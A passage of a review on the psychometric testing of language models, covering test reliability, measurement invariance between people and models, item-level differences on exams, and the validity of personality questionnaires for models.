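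Rewording the items is a much harder check. Lin cites a study by Oh and Demberg in which models' moral judgements changed dramatically when a label such as "Case 1" became "(A)". The label has nothing to do with morality, so a dependable test should give the same result with either label. Lin also mentions a false-belief story on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to zero when an object was on a box instead of in it. This is less clearly a matter of reliability, because an object on top of a box may be in plain view, so the change could alter the right answer as well as the wording.

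Reordering the options can reveal that a model favours a particular position. A model that always picks the first option will have perfect retest agreement if the order stays the same. Löhn and colleagues describe a study by Song and others that checked whether models gave the same answer to a personality question when the rating scale was reversed. The models either failed this check or chose the same answer whatever the question meant.

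A model that gives the same answer to every question can also look internally consistent. If it agrees with every statement, it will seem very sociable on a questionnaire that contains only statements like "I enjoy parties". Including statements with the opposite meaning helps to reveal this. Lin notes that some models have agreed both that they are introverts and that they are extroverts.

We can work out how much a variety of wordings is worth. Suppose researchers write $W$ acceptable wordings of a test and run each one $R$ times. Let $\sigma_w$ be the standard deviation of the model's average score between wordings, and $\sigma_r$ the standard deviation between runs of the same wording. If the wordings are like a random sample of those they could have used, the standard error of the overall average is

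$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{W} + \frac{\sigma_r^2}{WR}}$$

If the standard deviation is 10 points between wordings ($\sigma_w$) and 5 points between runs of the same wording ($\sigma_r$), running one wording 300 times leaves a standard error of about 10 points. Running 30 wordings ten times each also takes 300 runs, but reduces the standard error to 1.8 points.

Someone who ignored the wordings and treated the 300 runs as 300 people would report a standard error of only 0.3 points in the first case. Lin calls this mistake pseudoreplication. Löhn and colleagues found that researchers disagreed about whether to treat a single model as one person or as a whole population.

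### What 25 studies checked

Löhn and colleagues derived seven requirements from professional standards for testing people and used them to grade the 25 studies from 2022 and 2023 in their review. These studies used 34 tests of 12 constructs, and 17 of the studies tested only GPT-3 or later GPT models.

| Requirement | What the review found |
|---|---|
| Reliability for the intended use | 12 studies investigated it, seven only discussed it, and six did not mention it |
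| Validity for the intended use | Most gave no evidence |
| A format that suits the model | All made an effort, but none that converted a test showed that the new version was still valid |
| Test material that is not in the training data | Nine changed the items, and one of these showed that the changed items still worked |
| Validity for every model compared | Ten compared models, and one investigated this thoroughly |
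| Validated translations | This applied to two, and one used validated translations |
| A transparent procedure | Two fully met it |

None of the studies gave evidence of meeting all the requirements, even though the grading was lenient. A study could get the top grade with evidence of one form of reliability, even if it ignored the others. The reviewers agreed on each grade in meetings, so we can't tell how closely independent grades would have matched. But the gaps in the table are too large for a few disputed grades to explain.

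The transparency result is somewhat unfair to individual researchers. Many published their settings or code but missed the top grade because they had used a closed model, which its developer might withdraw. The result for changed items is more worrying, because checking them is fairly simple. In the one study that did, Coda-Forno and others compared a model's answers to the original and rephrased items of an anxiety test. The answers correlated significantly, and the total scores did not differ significantly. This is evidence that rephrasing had not turned the test into a different one, though it does not prove that either version measures anxiety in a model.

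### Better advice since 2023

Lin's workflow, first released as a preprint in 2025, guides researchers from choosing a claim to reporting it. Researchers who follow it must test a questionnaire or task on models before using it in an experiment, and show that scores are comparable between people and models before comparing averages.

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, July 2026) presents a checklist called GUIDE-LLM. Eighty experts voted on the final items, and an item needed more than two-thirds of the votes to stay. The 14 that remained cover the exact version of the model and the date of access, the settings, the number of runs, the full prompts, any cleaning of the answers, and whether people checked them. Guidetti and Ryan could not say which versions of OpenAI's models they had tested,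 and the checklist would have required them to record this.

The checklist asks researchers to disclose what they did, so they could truthfully complete all 14 items after running one prompt once, without learning anything about reliability. The question of whether the model might have trained on the test items is optional because it did not get enough votes. This may be partly because the checklist also covers studies that use models to transcribe interviews or write code, where leaked test items matter less. The checklist's online form, *GUIDE-LLM*, suggests rephrasing test items or using material that is not widely available.

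Some researchers have started to use the form, which appears in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), a preprint from October. One preprint is very little evidence of a general change. To know whether practice has improved, someone would need to grade recent studies as Löhn and colleagues graded the early ones. The two studies that used the card-sorting test suggest partial improvement. One averaged over many wordings and the other tested people on its adapted tasks, but neither did both.

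### Executive functions in small models

De Langis and colleagues wanted to know whether models that remember a lot can also control how they use that information. Psychologists call the abilities involved executive functions, which include working memory, attentional control and cognitive flexibility. As with digit span, the team used 30 prompt variants that differed in format and in the phrasing of the instructions.

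Besides digit span, the study used two tests that combine remembering with other work. In operation span, the test taker checks sums while remembering digits. In reading span, the test taker judges whether sentences make sense while remembering words. In another test, n-back, the test taker says whether the current letter matches the one a certain number of steps earlier. The main comparison used six models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2 families.

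| Task | Six models | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Operation span | 92–99% | 53% |
| Reading span | 66–98% | 48% |
| 2-back | 68–89% | 91% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |
| Flanker task with conflicting letters | 40–60% | 93–96% |
| Card sorting, close to human instructions | 12–32% | 77% |

The researchers concluded that the models have more working memory than people but weaker control. The human scores come from earlier publications, and no people took the text versions of the tests. The models' lead in the span tests may largely come from the same copying advantage they had in digit span.

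The weak control came partly from how the models answered. Letting a small Llama model reason at length before answering raised its accuracy on conflicting letters from 47% to 91%, and a larger Qwen model improved from 64% to 98.5%. Reasoning did not reliably help with card sorting. Qwen3 8B reached 53% with the strategy prompt, but a reasoning version of Llama got 14% with the human instructions, and the models often failed to finish within 30,000 tokens. These models were fairly small, and the other study found stronger results, so there is good reason not to generalise these findings to all models.

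### A battery that people took too

Haznitrama and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on card sorting and two other tests. In their test of spatial working memory, the solver opens boxes one at a time to find a hidden token. When they find it, the token moves to a box where it has not been before. A good solver avoids reopening boxes that can't contain it. The score is

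$$S = \frac{T_f}{T}\left(1-\frac{n_{err}}{n_{valid}}\right)$$

where $T_f$ is the number of tokens found, $T$ is the number to find, $n_{err}$ is the number of avoidable mistakes, and $n_{valid}$ is the number of valid guesses. Someone who finds all eight tokens in 24 guesses with three such mistakes scores 0.875.

People normally have to remember which boxes they have opened, while the models could read the whole history. The 11 human participants averaged 0.90 without the history and 0.98 with it, and they said that forgetting caused most of their mistakes. The version for models therefore leaves out most of what makes the test hard for people. Haznitrama and colleagues acknowledge this and say that their version measures only how well a solver uses the information. This claim is easier to defend than one about working memory as a whole, and they could support it because they had tested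 people with and without the history.

The best models matched people when the boxes were presented as text. With pictures alone, several scored close to zero on the harder version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the picture. The researchers concluded that people struggle to remember information, while models struggle to manipulate information they already have. But with the text, a model also no longer has to read the picture correctly. A model that misreads a picture may reopen a box because it is wrong about which one it opened before, so the result doesn't clearly show whether the models' difficulty lies in manipulating information or in reading pictures.

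Some models' scores also varied widely between identical runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 over three runs of the easier picture version, with a standard deviation of 0.38, so a single run would have been nearly useless as an estimate. People's scores were fairly stable over three runs, with a reliability of 0.74, just below the 0.75 that the researchers cite as the usual threshold for good reliability.

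The other test was based on Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which the solver completes a three-by-three grid of patterns. For the text version, the researchers replaced the shapes with strings of characters, which might, for example, get two characters longer with each cell. They argue that both versions measure fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, because this ability does not depend on whether a problem uses words or pictures. But even if that is true of the ability, the strings could still be a poor measure of it. People scored 81% on the picture version in an earlier study, while nine people who took the text version got 43% of its multiple-choice questions right. Having to count vowels or check alphabetical order may account for some of the difference.

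The researchers also had people and models write the missing string instead of choosing it from eight options.

| Solver | Multiple choice | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 69% | 55.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% | 38.5% |
| GPT-5 | 54% | 60.5% |
| People | 43% | 44% |

GPT-5 came last of the three models on multiple choice and first on written answers. With 200 items, the standard error of each model's score is about 3.5 points, so Claude's fall is too large to attribute to chance, though chance might explain GPT-5's rise. Two people who each used only one of the formats could confidently arrive at different rankings.

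People also broadly agreed about which versions of the box and card tests were harder. Only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro showed a similar pattern of difficulty. For the other eight models, the correlation with people was near zero or negative. Average scores alone would not have shown this difference, though the result is tentative because there were so few participants.

### The same model at 70% and 100%

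The software around a model, often called a harness, can affect its test result even more than letting a person take notes can affect theirs. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games that come without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. In November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to results from the test's makers that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

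The two setups differ in what the model can keep from one move to the next. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard setup lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to write, while the adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The adapted setup raised the earlier GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7% to 98.6% at maximum reasoning effort and from 17.5% to 98% at low effort.

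The effect of a change in test setup can easily be mistaken for progress between models. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official setup, which, as The Decoder reported, discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes much better results from the same model with its reasoning retained. Comparing the 7.8% with GPT-6 Astra's best score of 99.9% would therefore combine the effects of the new model and the new setup. Astra's standard score of 62.7% is a much fairer comparison, and still a very large improvement. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that OpenAI had used the higher figure to announce that artificial general intelligence had arrived.

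Which setup is better depends on the purpose. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare developers' models through the same minimal interface, and the adapted one to measure what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. The adapted score is more relevant to a company that will use those features.

The adapted setup seems closer in one respect to the conditions people played under. The roughly 500 members of the public who played the games could remember what they had been thinking a move earlier, while a model that loses its reasoning has only its notes. But people also forget things, and they had no written notes, so a setup that preserves a model's reasoning exactly may give it an advantage. Testing people with a notepad would show how much notes help them and make a comparison with the standard setup fairer.

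## Measurement invariance between people and models

Giving people and models the same notepad and the same scoring rule makes a comparison fairer, but a person and a model that both score 70% may still differ in ability. Psychologists face this problem when they compare groups of people. Suppose a mathematics test consists of long word problems, and some of the pupils are still learning the language. These learners will get fewer questions right than native speakers who are equally good at mathematics, so a learner and a native speaker with the same score will not have the same mathematical ability.

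A test has measurement invariance when this does not happen. In a definition that William Meredith published in 1993, $X$ stands for the answers, $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi) for the level of the construct, and $g$ for the group a test taker belongs to:

$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

$F$ is the probability distribution of the answers. The left side describes test takers in group $g$ at a given level of the construct, and the right side describes all test takers at that level. If the two sides are equal, then once we know a test taker's level, knowing their group does not help us predict their answers.

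The groups can still have different average scores. Adults score higher than children on vocabulary tests because they know more words. The test is invariant as long as an adult and a child who know the same number of words have the same chance of each score.

### The same score, different abilities

To check the condition, researchers usually assume a simple equation for each item $i$:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

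The intercept $\alpha_i$ is the expected score of a test taker whose $\xi$ is zero. The factor loading $\lambda_i$ is how many points the expected score rises when $\xi$ rises by one unit. The last term, $\varepsilon_i$, covers everything else that affects the answer, such as luck, and averages zero.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 2 and $\lambda$ is 1.5 for people, while $\alpha$ is 5 and $\lambda$ is 0.5 for models. If we ignore luck, we can calculate the ability behind each score.

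| Score | Ability of a person with this score | Ability of a model with this score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 6.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 |

When a person and a model both score 5, the person is more able, but when both score 8, the model is more able. Going from 5 to 8 takes two extra units of ability for a person and six for a model. The scores can also put two test takers in the wrong order. For example, a model that scores 7.5 has an ability of 5, which is higher than that of a person who scores 8.

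Anyone who knew these four numbers could convert the scores and compare the abilities fairly, but researchers have to estimate the numbers from the answers.

### Four levels of invariance

Factor analysis estimates the loadings from how the items vary together. If two items depend on the same latent variable and have nothing else in common, their covariance is

$$\text{Cov}(X_1, X_2) = \lambda_1 \lambda_2 \,\text{Var}(\xi)$$

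In a confirmatory factor analysis, researchers state in advance which items depend on which latent variable, and software finds the loadings that best reproduce the covariances in the data. In a multi-group analysis, they fit the model to both groups at once and require more and more of its parameters to be equal in both. Each level in the table keeps the requirements of the levels above it.

| Level | What must be the same in both groups | What researchers can then compare |
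|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items depend on which latent variable | The broad structure of the abilities |
| Metric | The loadings | How strongly the ability is related to other things |
| Scalar | The intercepts | The groups' average ability |
| Strict | The variance of $\varepsilon$ | The spread of raw scores as well as their averages |

If $\varepsilon$ is normally distributed, only strict invariance fully meets Meredith's condition. With scalar invariance alone, a person and a model of equal ability would have the same expected score, but the model's scores might vary more around it. The invented test above would fail metric invariance because its loadings differ.

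At each level, researchers check whether the new requirement makes the model fit the data much worse. They commonly measure fit with the comparative fit index (CFI), which shows how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated. The maximum is 1, and psychologists often want at least 0.95. Under a widely used rule from Cheung and Rensvold, researchers reject a level of invariance if it lowers the CFI by more than 0.01. If only a few items cause the drop, researchers can let those items differ and base the comparison on the rest. In a small sample, finding no difference is weak evidence of invariance, since the test could easily have missed one.

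Many human tests do not reach the higher levels of invariance either. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, is built on a survey index that is not invariant across countries. Christian Welzel, who created the index, considers strict invariance too demanding, while Meuleman and others reply that ignoring violations distorts the conclusions. If invariance fails between people in two countries, its failure between people and models is not a sign of anything peculiar to models, but it still matters when claiming that a model has more or less of an ability than people do.

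### Fixing a common scale

A latent variable has no natural zero, which limits what any invariance test can detect. For example, a test might have three items, each with a loading of 1 in both groups. People might average 5 points on every item, while models average 7, 7 and 5.

Models may have two more units of the ability than people, and the last item may be unusually hard for them. Or models and people may be equally able, and the other two items may be unusually easy for models because the answers were in their training data. Both explanations fit the averages exactly. To choose between them, researchers have to assume that at least one item, called an anchor, works the same way in both groups. Models come out equal to people if the anchor is the last item, and ahead if it is either of the others. Latent variables also have no natural unit, so researchers have to make a similar assumption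 about at least one loading.

Invariance tests can therefore detect an item that behaves differently from the others, but not a bias that affects all items equally. If contamination had added two points to every item, models would average 7 on all three, just as they would if they had two more units of ability. A published test could pass every level of invariance because the whole test had leaked. Items that no model has seen make better anchors, although they could favour one group for some other reason.

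### Items that are right or wrong

The linear equation suits ratings on a scale. For an item that is simply right or wrong, it could predict a chance of success above 100%, so researchers use an S-shaped curve instead:

$$P(X_i = 1 \mid \xi) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_i(\xi - b_i)}}$$

Here $b_i$ is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a test taker has a 50% chance of success. The discrimination, $a_i$, controls how sharply that chance rises with ability. *Can Transformer Language Models Predict Psychometric Properties?* (2021) uses a version with a third parameter, which normally accounts for lucky guesses.

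Suppose an item has a discrimination of 1 in both groups, and a difficulty of 0 for people and 1 for models. A person with an ability of 1 will pass it 73% of the time, and an equally able model only 50%. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. A difference in pass rates is not enough to show it, because one group may be more able. If only the difficulties differ, the same group has the advantage at every level of ability, but if the discriminations differ, which group has the advantage can depend on the level of ability.

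*Learning Latent Parameters without Human Response Patterns* (2019) compared item difficulties estimated from people with those estimated from neural networks of the time. The two sets correlated positively, but less closely than difficulties estimated from two halves of a human sample, which had a rank correlation of about 0.99. A high correlation would not have been enough to show invariance, because the items could all be harder for models by the same amount. *Psychometric Alignment* (2024) therefore checks whether the differences in difficulty are small as well as whether the correlation is high.

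### Six chatbots and two exams

The most direct check on tests of ability is *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, by Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues. They gave six chatbots a 22-question chemistry test that 931 secondary school students had taken, and the 40 quantitative questions of a university entrance exam that more than 4,800 people had taken. The chatbots were an older and a newer one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the researchers ran each one 20 times. To their knowledge, nobody had applied differential item functioning analysis to chatbots before.

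To find students and chatbots of similar ability, they used the rest score, which is the number of correct answers on all the other questions. For each question they then fitted

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 R + \beta_2 G + \beta_3 R G$$

where $P$ is the chance of a right answer, $R$ is the rest score, and $G$ is 0 for students and 1 for chatbots. If $\beta_2$ and $\beta_3$ are both zero, students and chatbots with the same rest score have the same chance. They flagged a question if either term was statistically significant and the two together improved the fit by more than a set amount.

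The method flagged 10 questions on each exam. The table gives pass rates for four of the flagged chemistry questions.

| What the question involved | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Conservation of matter | 48.4% | 97.9% |
| Oxidation states | 37.4% | 80.2% |
| Reading a partial diagram of a solution | 91.8% | 47.9% |
| Inferring amounts of gas from their volumes | 78.3% | 36.5% |

Averaged over all 22 questions, students got 71% right and chatbots 76%. The averages were close even though each group did much better than the other on some questions. A test with more diagrams would have favoured the students, and one with more questions about oxidation the chatbots.

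Zeinfeld and colleagues checked the method 50 times, each time replacing the chatbots with a random sample of students. The method never flagged a question on the entrance exam. On the chemistry test it repeatedly flagged three questions, all of which correlated very weakly with the rest of the test. One of the three was also among the 10 questions flagged for the chatbots, so excluding it leaves nine.

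They also used the older Mantel–Haenszel method, which compares the groups within bands of similar rest scores. It flagged 17 chemistry questions and 29 on the entrance exam. These included all 20 questions flagged by logistic regression, but each of those is listed as favouring the opposite group. For instance, the Mantel–Haenszel results give chatbots the advantage on the partial diagram question, which chatbots got right about half as often as students did. A reversed label seems more likely than a real disagreement, and the pass rates fit the logistic regression.

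One larger reason for caution is that the rest score measures ability fairly only if most of the other questions work the same way for students and chatbots. If nearly half of the chemistry questions do not, students and chatbots with equal rest scores may differ in ability.

The other is that 120 runs of six chatbots are not 120 independent test takers. If $n$ test takers come in clusters of size $m$, and members of a cluster have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they carry about as much information about an average as

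$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 20 runs per chatbot and a correlation of 0.9, the 120 runs would be worth about seven test takers. The check with random students does not address this, because those students were independent of each other. A stricter check would replace the chatbots with six students, each copied 20 times with small changes. Many questions might then be flagged merely because any six students have their own strengths and weaknesses.

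The four gaps in the table are very large, and two chemistry experts found plausible reasons for them. Chatbots did well on questions that depend on applying a formal rule, and worse on those involving diagrams, subtle wording or several steps of calculation. But the experts knew which group had the advantage on each question when they explained the gaps, and they did not examine the unflagged questions.

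### Who is the test taker?

Factor analysis requires many test takers who differ from one another, so a single model that takes a test once provides no covariances to analyse. With language models, it is unclear who the test takers should be. Researchers have treated a model such as GPT-4 both as an individual and as a population, and *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) found no agreement on which is right.

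Running the same model a hundred times is more like giving one person a test a hundred times than like testing a hundred people, because the runs differ only in the random choice of tokens. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) found repeated runs so consistent that the answers could be used to identify the model.

This matters because variation within one subject can follow a different pattern from variation between subjects. People who type fast tend to make fewer mistakes than people who type slowly, because they have had more practice. But any one typist makes mistakes more often when typing faster. Speed and accuracy would therefore be positively correlated in a factor analysis of many typists and negatively correlated in an analysis of one typist over many days. Both results would be correct, but the difference between them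 would not show that the typing test measures something different in that typist.

Researchers can also tell a model to answer as different people, or personas. This usually produces more variation, but the variation is between characters the model portrays. On an ability test, the model would have to portray people who get answers wrong. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) warns that simulated test takers often differ too little from each other. Estimates of item difficulty then become unreliable, especially for easy items that nearly all the simulated test takers pass.

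Testing many different models is the closest equivalent to testing many people. But many models are variants of the same original, so they are related, much like runs of one chatbot. If 54 models came from 23 families of similar size, and models within a family had a correlation of 0.8, they would be equivalent to about 26 independent models by the formula above. It is also unclear what counts as a representative sample of models. Sühr and colleagues point out that some models on public leaderboards are built for narrow purposes, such as writing code, and may form a distinct group. Psychologists can sample a country's adults at random, but nobody has an equivalent list of models to sample from, or a reason to count a model with a million users the same as one with ten.

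If everyone in a sample passes an item, or everyone fails it, the item has zero covariance with every other item, so the data contain no information about its factor loading. In *Performance of ChatGPT on the Test of Understanding Graphs in Kinematics* (2023), ChatGPT's total scores on a physics test varied much less than students' scores, and ChatGPT got some questions right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time.

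### Personality tests on three early models

The best-known evidence about invariance in language models concerns personality. Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and open-mindedness. They measure these with questionnaires in which people rate how well statements describe them. Agreeing with some statements indicates a high level of a trait, while agreeing with others indicates a low level.

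In 2023 Sühr and colleagues gave a 50-item questionnaire to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and compared their answers with those of about a million people online. Some statements were worded in the opposite direction to the rest, and the researchers reversed the scores on these so that a consistent person would average about the same on both kinds. They then measured the tendency to agree regardless of content by subtracting one average from the other. People averaged close to zero. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which was higher than 89% of people, but the difference was not statistically significant. The other two models scored about 1.5. A program that always agreed would score 4.

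*GYROval* cites a larger effect of the same kind. Average scores on statements and their opposites correlated negatively in people (−0.69 to −0.82), as they should, but positively in language models (+0.61 to +0.81).

Sühr and colleagues then turned to the BFI-2, a 60-item Big Five questionnaire. When asked the same item repeatedly, the models usually gave the same answer, even at a temperature of 1. To create variation, the researchers used 100 short personas, such as a vegan with a marketing job who did yoga every day and meditated a lot. In people, the items fall into five clear groups, one for each trait. None of the models showed this pattern, though GPT-4 partly separated statements from their opposites.

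The table shows confirmatory factor analysis results for personas that answered all 60 items in one conversation. The middle two columns of fit values are averages over the five traits. Alpha is Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency.

| Test taker | Alpha | CFI, one factor per trait | CFI, three subscales per trait | CFI, all five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.32 |
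| GPT-3.5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| GPT-4 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| People | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

Llama 2 had the highest alpha but a very poor fit, so its answers were consistent but did not follow the structure that the scoring assumes. A researcher who checked only reliability would have missed this problem.

The human results are also mostly well below 0.95. One factor per trait fitted GPT-4's answers about as well as people's, so that column is no evidence of a difference between them. The three-subscale column is much more informative, because the fit was far better for people than for any of the models. Adding a factor for the tendency to agree brought the human fit to acceptable levels or very close to them, but the software could not find a solution for the models. The human figure for all five traits comes from the other questionnaire, so it is only a rough guide.

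Sühr and colleagues did not run a multi-group analysis. They reasoned that if the human structure does not fit the models' answers at all, testing whether its loadings are equal is pointless. The models therefore failed at the configural level, which is normally tested before the loadings. But thin personas could be partly responsible. Details such as doing yoga and working in marketing give a model little basis for portraying someone as anxious or careless, so five separate traits might not appear in its answers even if it could portray them.

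### A loading of 0.25

The 2026 paper by Sühr and colleagues gives a simpler example using one BFI-2 item, about being inventive and finding clever ways to do things. This time GPT-4 answered without a persona. The researchers ran it 100 times at a temperature of 1, keeping its earlier answers in the conversation. They had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because its answers to them never varied between runs.

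The item's standardised loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in GPT-4's runs. Standardised loadings work like correlations, so squaring them gives the share of the item's variation that is associated with the trait, which is 36% in people and about 6% in GPT-4. The researchers conclude that this item can't be used to measure a model's personality.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. If we treat the loadings as ordinary correlations, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.06 to 0.43 for GPT-4 and 0.54 to 0.66 for people. But the real uncertainty is larger, because the researchers estimated the traits from the same 100 runs.

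They did this with principal component analysis, which combines the items into a few weighted sums that capture as much of the variation as possible. They ran it only on GPT-4's answers and matched the components to traits by which items loaded most on them. The human loading came from an earlier study by the questionnaire's developers. Because 18 items were missing, GPT-4's "open-mindedness" component was built from a different set of answers from the human one, so the two loadings may describe the item's relation to two different things. A multi-group confirmatory analysis would have defined the trait by the same items in both groups and tested directly whether the loadings were equal.

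Standardised loadings also depend on how much the test takers vary. If $\sigma_\xi$ is the standard deviation of the trait and $\sigma_\varepsilon$ that of everything else, the standardised loading is

$$\lambda^{*} = \frac{\lambda\,\sigma_\xi}{\sqrt{\lambda^2\sigma_\xi^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}}$$

With $\lambda = 0.6$, $\sigma_\xi = 1$ and $\sigma_\varepsilon = 0.8$, this is 0.60, the human value. If the item stays the same but $\sigma_\xi$ falls to 0.34, the standardised loading falls to 0.25. An invariant item could therefore produce both published loadings if GPT-4's runs differed much less from each other than people do, and the 18 constant items suggest that they differed very little. This doesn't show that the item is invariant, since the other influences on GPT-4's answers may have varied less too, but it means that the two loadings can't show whether it is. Multi-group analyses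 avoid the problem by comparing unstandardised loadings.

The comparison also compares variation within one model with variation between people. GPT-4's answers could resemble those of a single open-minded person, whose answers change slightly from day to day for reasons unrelated to open-mindedness. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is disputable, and conclude only that the test is invalid for models treated this way. Their earlier experiments with personas also found no invariance, so their broader argument does not depend on this one item. The example justifies not scoring GPT-4 as if the human loadings applied to it, but it is much weaker evidence that personality works differently in models.

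### Digital twins of real people

Richer descriptions of people seem to help models reproduce the structure of their answers. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, gave newer models real people's answers to earlier surveys and had each model fill in a Big Five questionnaire as each person would. They varied how much information the models were given about each person, and compared the structure of the models' answers with that of the people's own.

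One of the four models, Gemma 4 31B, reproduced the five groups of items found in people, whatever information it received. GPT-OSS-120B did so in four conditions, DeepSeek V4-Flash in three and Qwen 3.5 Plus in one. So models can now achieve configural invariance, which the 2023 models lacked, at least some of the time. But no comparison between people and twins reached metric invariance. More than half of the items had significantly different loadings, often higher for the twins.

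Higher loadings can make a questionnaire look better than it is, because the model may be following a stereotype in which someone outgoing in one respect is outgoing in all. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) likewise found that 37 models answering as real Lithuanian employees tended to give answers that were too coherent and used too little of the rating scale. The best model reproduced the statistical patterns of the human data no better than a simple statistical method that involved no language model.

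Both studies are about how well models imitate people, which matters to researchers who want to replace survey respondents with models. They don't show whether a questionnaire measures anything about the model itself.

### The missing study of an ability test

These results can't simply be extended to tests of memory or reasoning, because personality questionnaires have no right answers and a model's training may affect how it describes itself without affecting how well it reasons. For tests of memory or reasoning, no published study seems to have examined people and models together at all four levels of invariance. The closest are Zeinfeld and colleagues' study of individual exam questions and studies that compare the structure of abilities.

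The largest of these studies, *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), gave text versions of 13 cognitive tasks to 54 models with public weights, from 23 families, and measured how the scores correlated across models. It compared some of these correlations with data from 345 people who had done five of the tasks: digit span, n-back and three tests of cognitive control.

If the tasks measure two abilities, tasks meant to measure the same ability should correlate more strongly than tasks meant to measure different ones. The average correlation was 0.16 higher for same-ability tasks in people, but 0.02 lower in models. The 95% interval for the difference between people and models ran from −0.10 to 0.37, so it is unclear whether the human pattern holds in models. Digit span and n-back, the two tests of working memory, had a correlation of 0.32 in people and 0.08 in models. The models'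 scores were very reliable, so random error does not explain the weak correlation.

Hou and colleagues also sorted all 13 tasks into five groups, such as working memory and social reasoning, and checked whether a model's scores on the other tasks in a group helped predict its score on the remaining one. Those scores helped very little, and about 15% of random groupings did at least as well. The scores mainly shared a general dimension that correlated at 0.80 with the logarithm of model size. Bigger models tended to do better on most tasks, which makes separate abilities harder to detect.

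These results are some evidence against configural invariance, but they do not formally test it. The models took text versions of the tasks, which no one gave to people. Hou and colleagues compared scores on whole tasks, so they did not test whether individual items have the same loadings or intercepts in both groups. The models could also see earlier letters and words throughout the memory tasks, which could by itself change how those tasks correlate.

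An earlier study of models alone gives similar evidence. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac tried to fit a structure based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities to models' benchmark scores. They had to abandon that structure because the analysis produced negative variances, which are impossible, and they found a very strong general factor instead. Some pairs of tests, such as European and American history, had correlations as high as 0.97 across models. Correlations that high make it hard to tell whether two tests measure one ability or two, or whether both just reflect the size of the model.

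*M3GIA* (2024) tests the general ability of AI models that handle both images and text. It fitted a factor model based on the same theory to people only, using data from 80 people in each language. Using the human loadings to calculate an AI model's general ability would assume at least metric invariance, and comparing the result with a human average would also assume scalar invariance.

A proper study would need many unrelated models, and new items that people and models both sometimes get wrong, given to both in the same form. Psychologists usually want at least a few hundred people for a multi-group factor analysis, while *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that the first factor study of language models had a sample of 29. A few hundred unrelated models may not exist. Sühr and colleagues suggest that models may change too quickly to define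 a stable population, in which case researchers would need validation methods that don't require one.

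## Checking whether scores reflect the intended construct

A test can work in exactly the same way for people and models and still measure the wrong thing. For example, a questionnaire meant to measure honesty might measure how well a test taker can tell which answers sound honest. Psychologists have three main checks on what scores reflect:

- Internal structure: items meant to measure the same construct should vary together more than items meant to measure different ones. A test fails if its items form other groups, such as all the negatively worded ones, or no clear groups at all.
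- Convergent and discriminant evidence: a test fails if an expected correlation with a related measure is missing or has the wrong sign, or if everything correlates equally with everything else.
- Prediction: scores should predict what test takers do outside the test. A test fails if high and low scorers behave alike, or differ in the opposite way to the one the theory predicts.

Researchers have mostly applied these checks to questionnaires about personality and attitudes. Evidence about ability tests is scarcer and raises different problems.

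### Items that group by wording

In *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024) gave two personality questionnaires to 365 British adults and collected about 400 responses from each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo. One questionnaire, the HEXACO-60, has ten statements for each of six traits, including honesty-humility and extraversion. The other, the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, has 42 statements about traits such as sadistic cruelty. To make the models' answers vary, the researchers drew a random temperature between 0 and 1 for each response.

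GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items every time, which made factor analysis impossible. The other two models' answers to the dark-traits scale had too little in common to support any factors, so only their answers to the HEXACO-60 were left. When the researchers tried to fit its six traits, they got impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and no solution for GPT-4. The six traits did not fit people's answers well either, with a comparative fit index of only 0.75.

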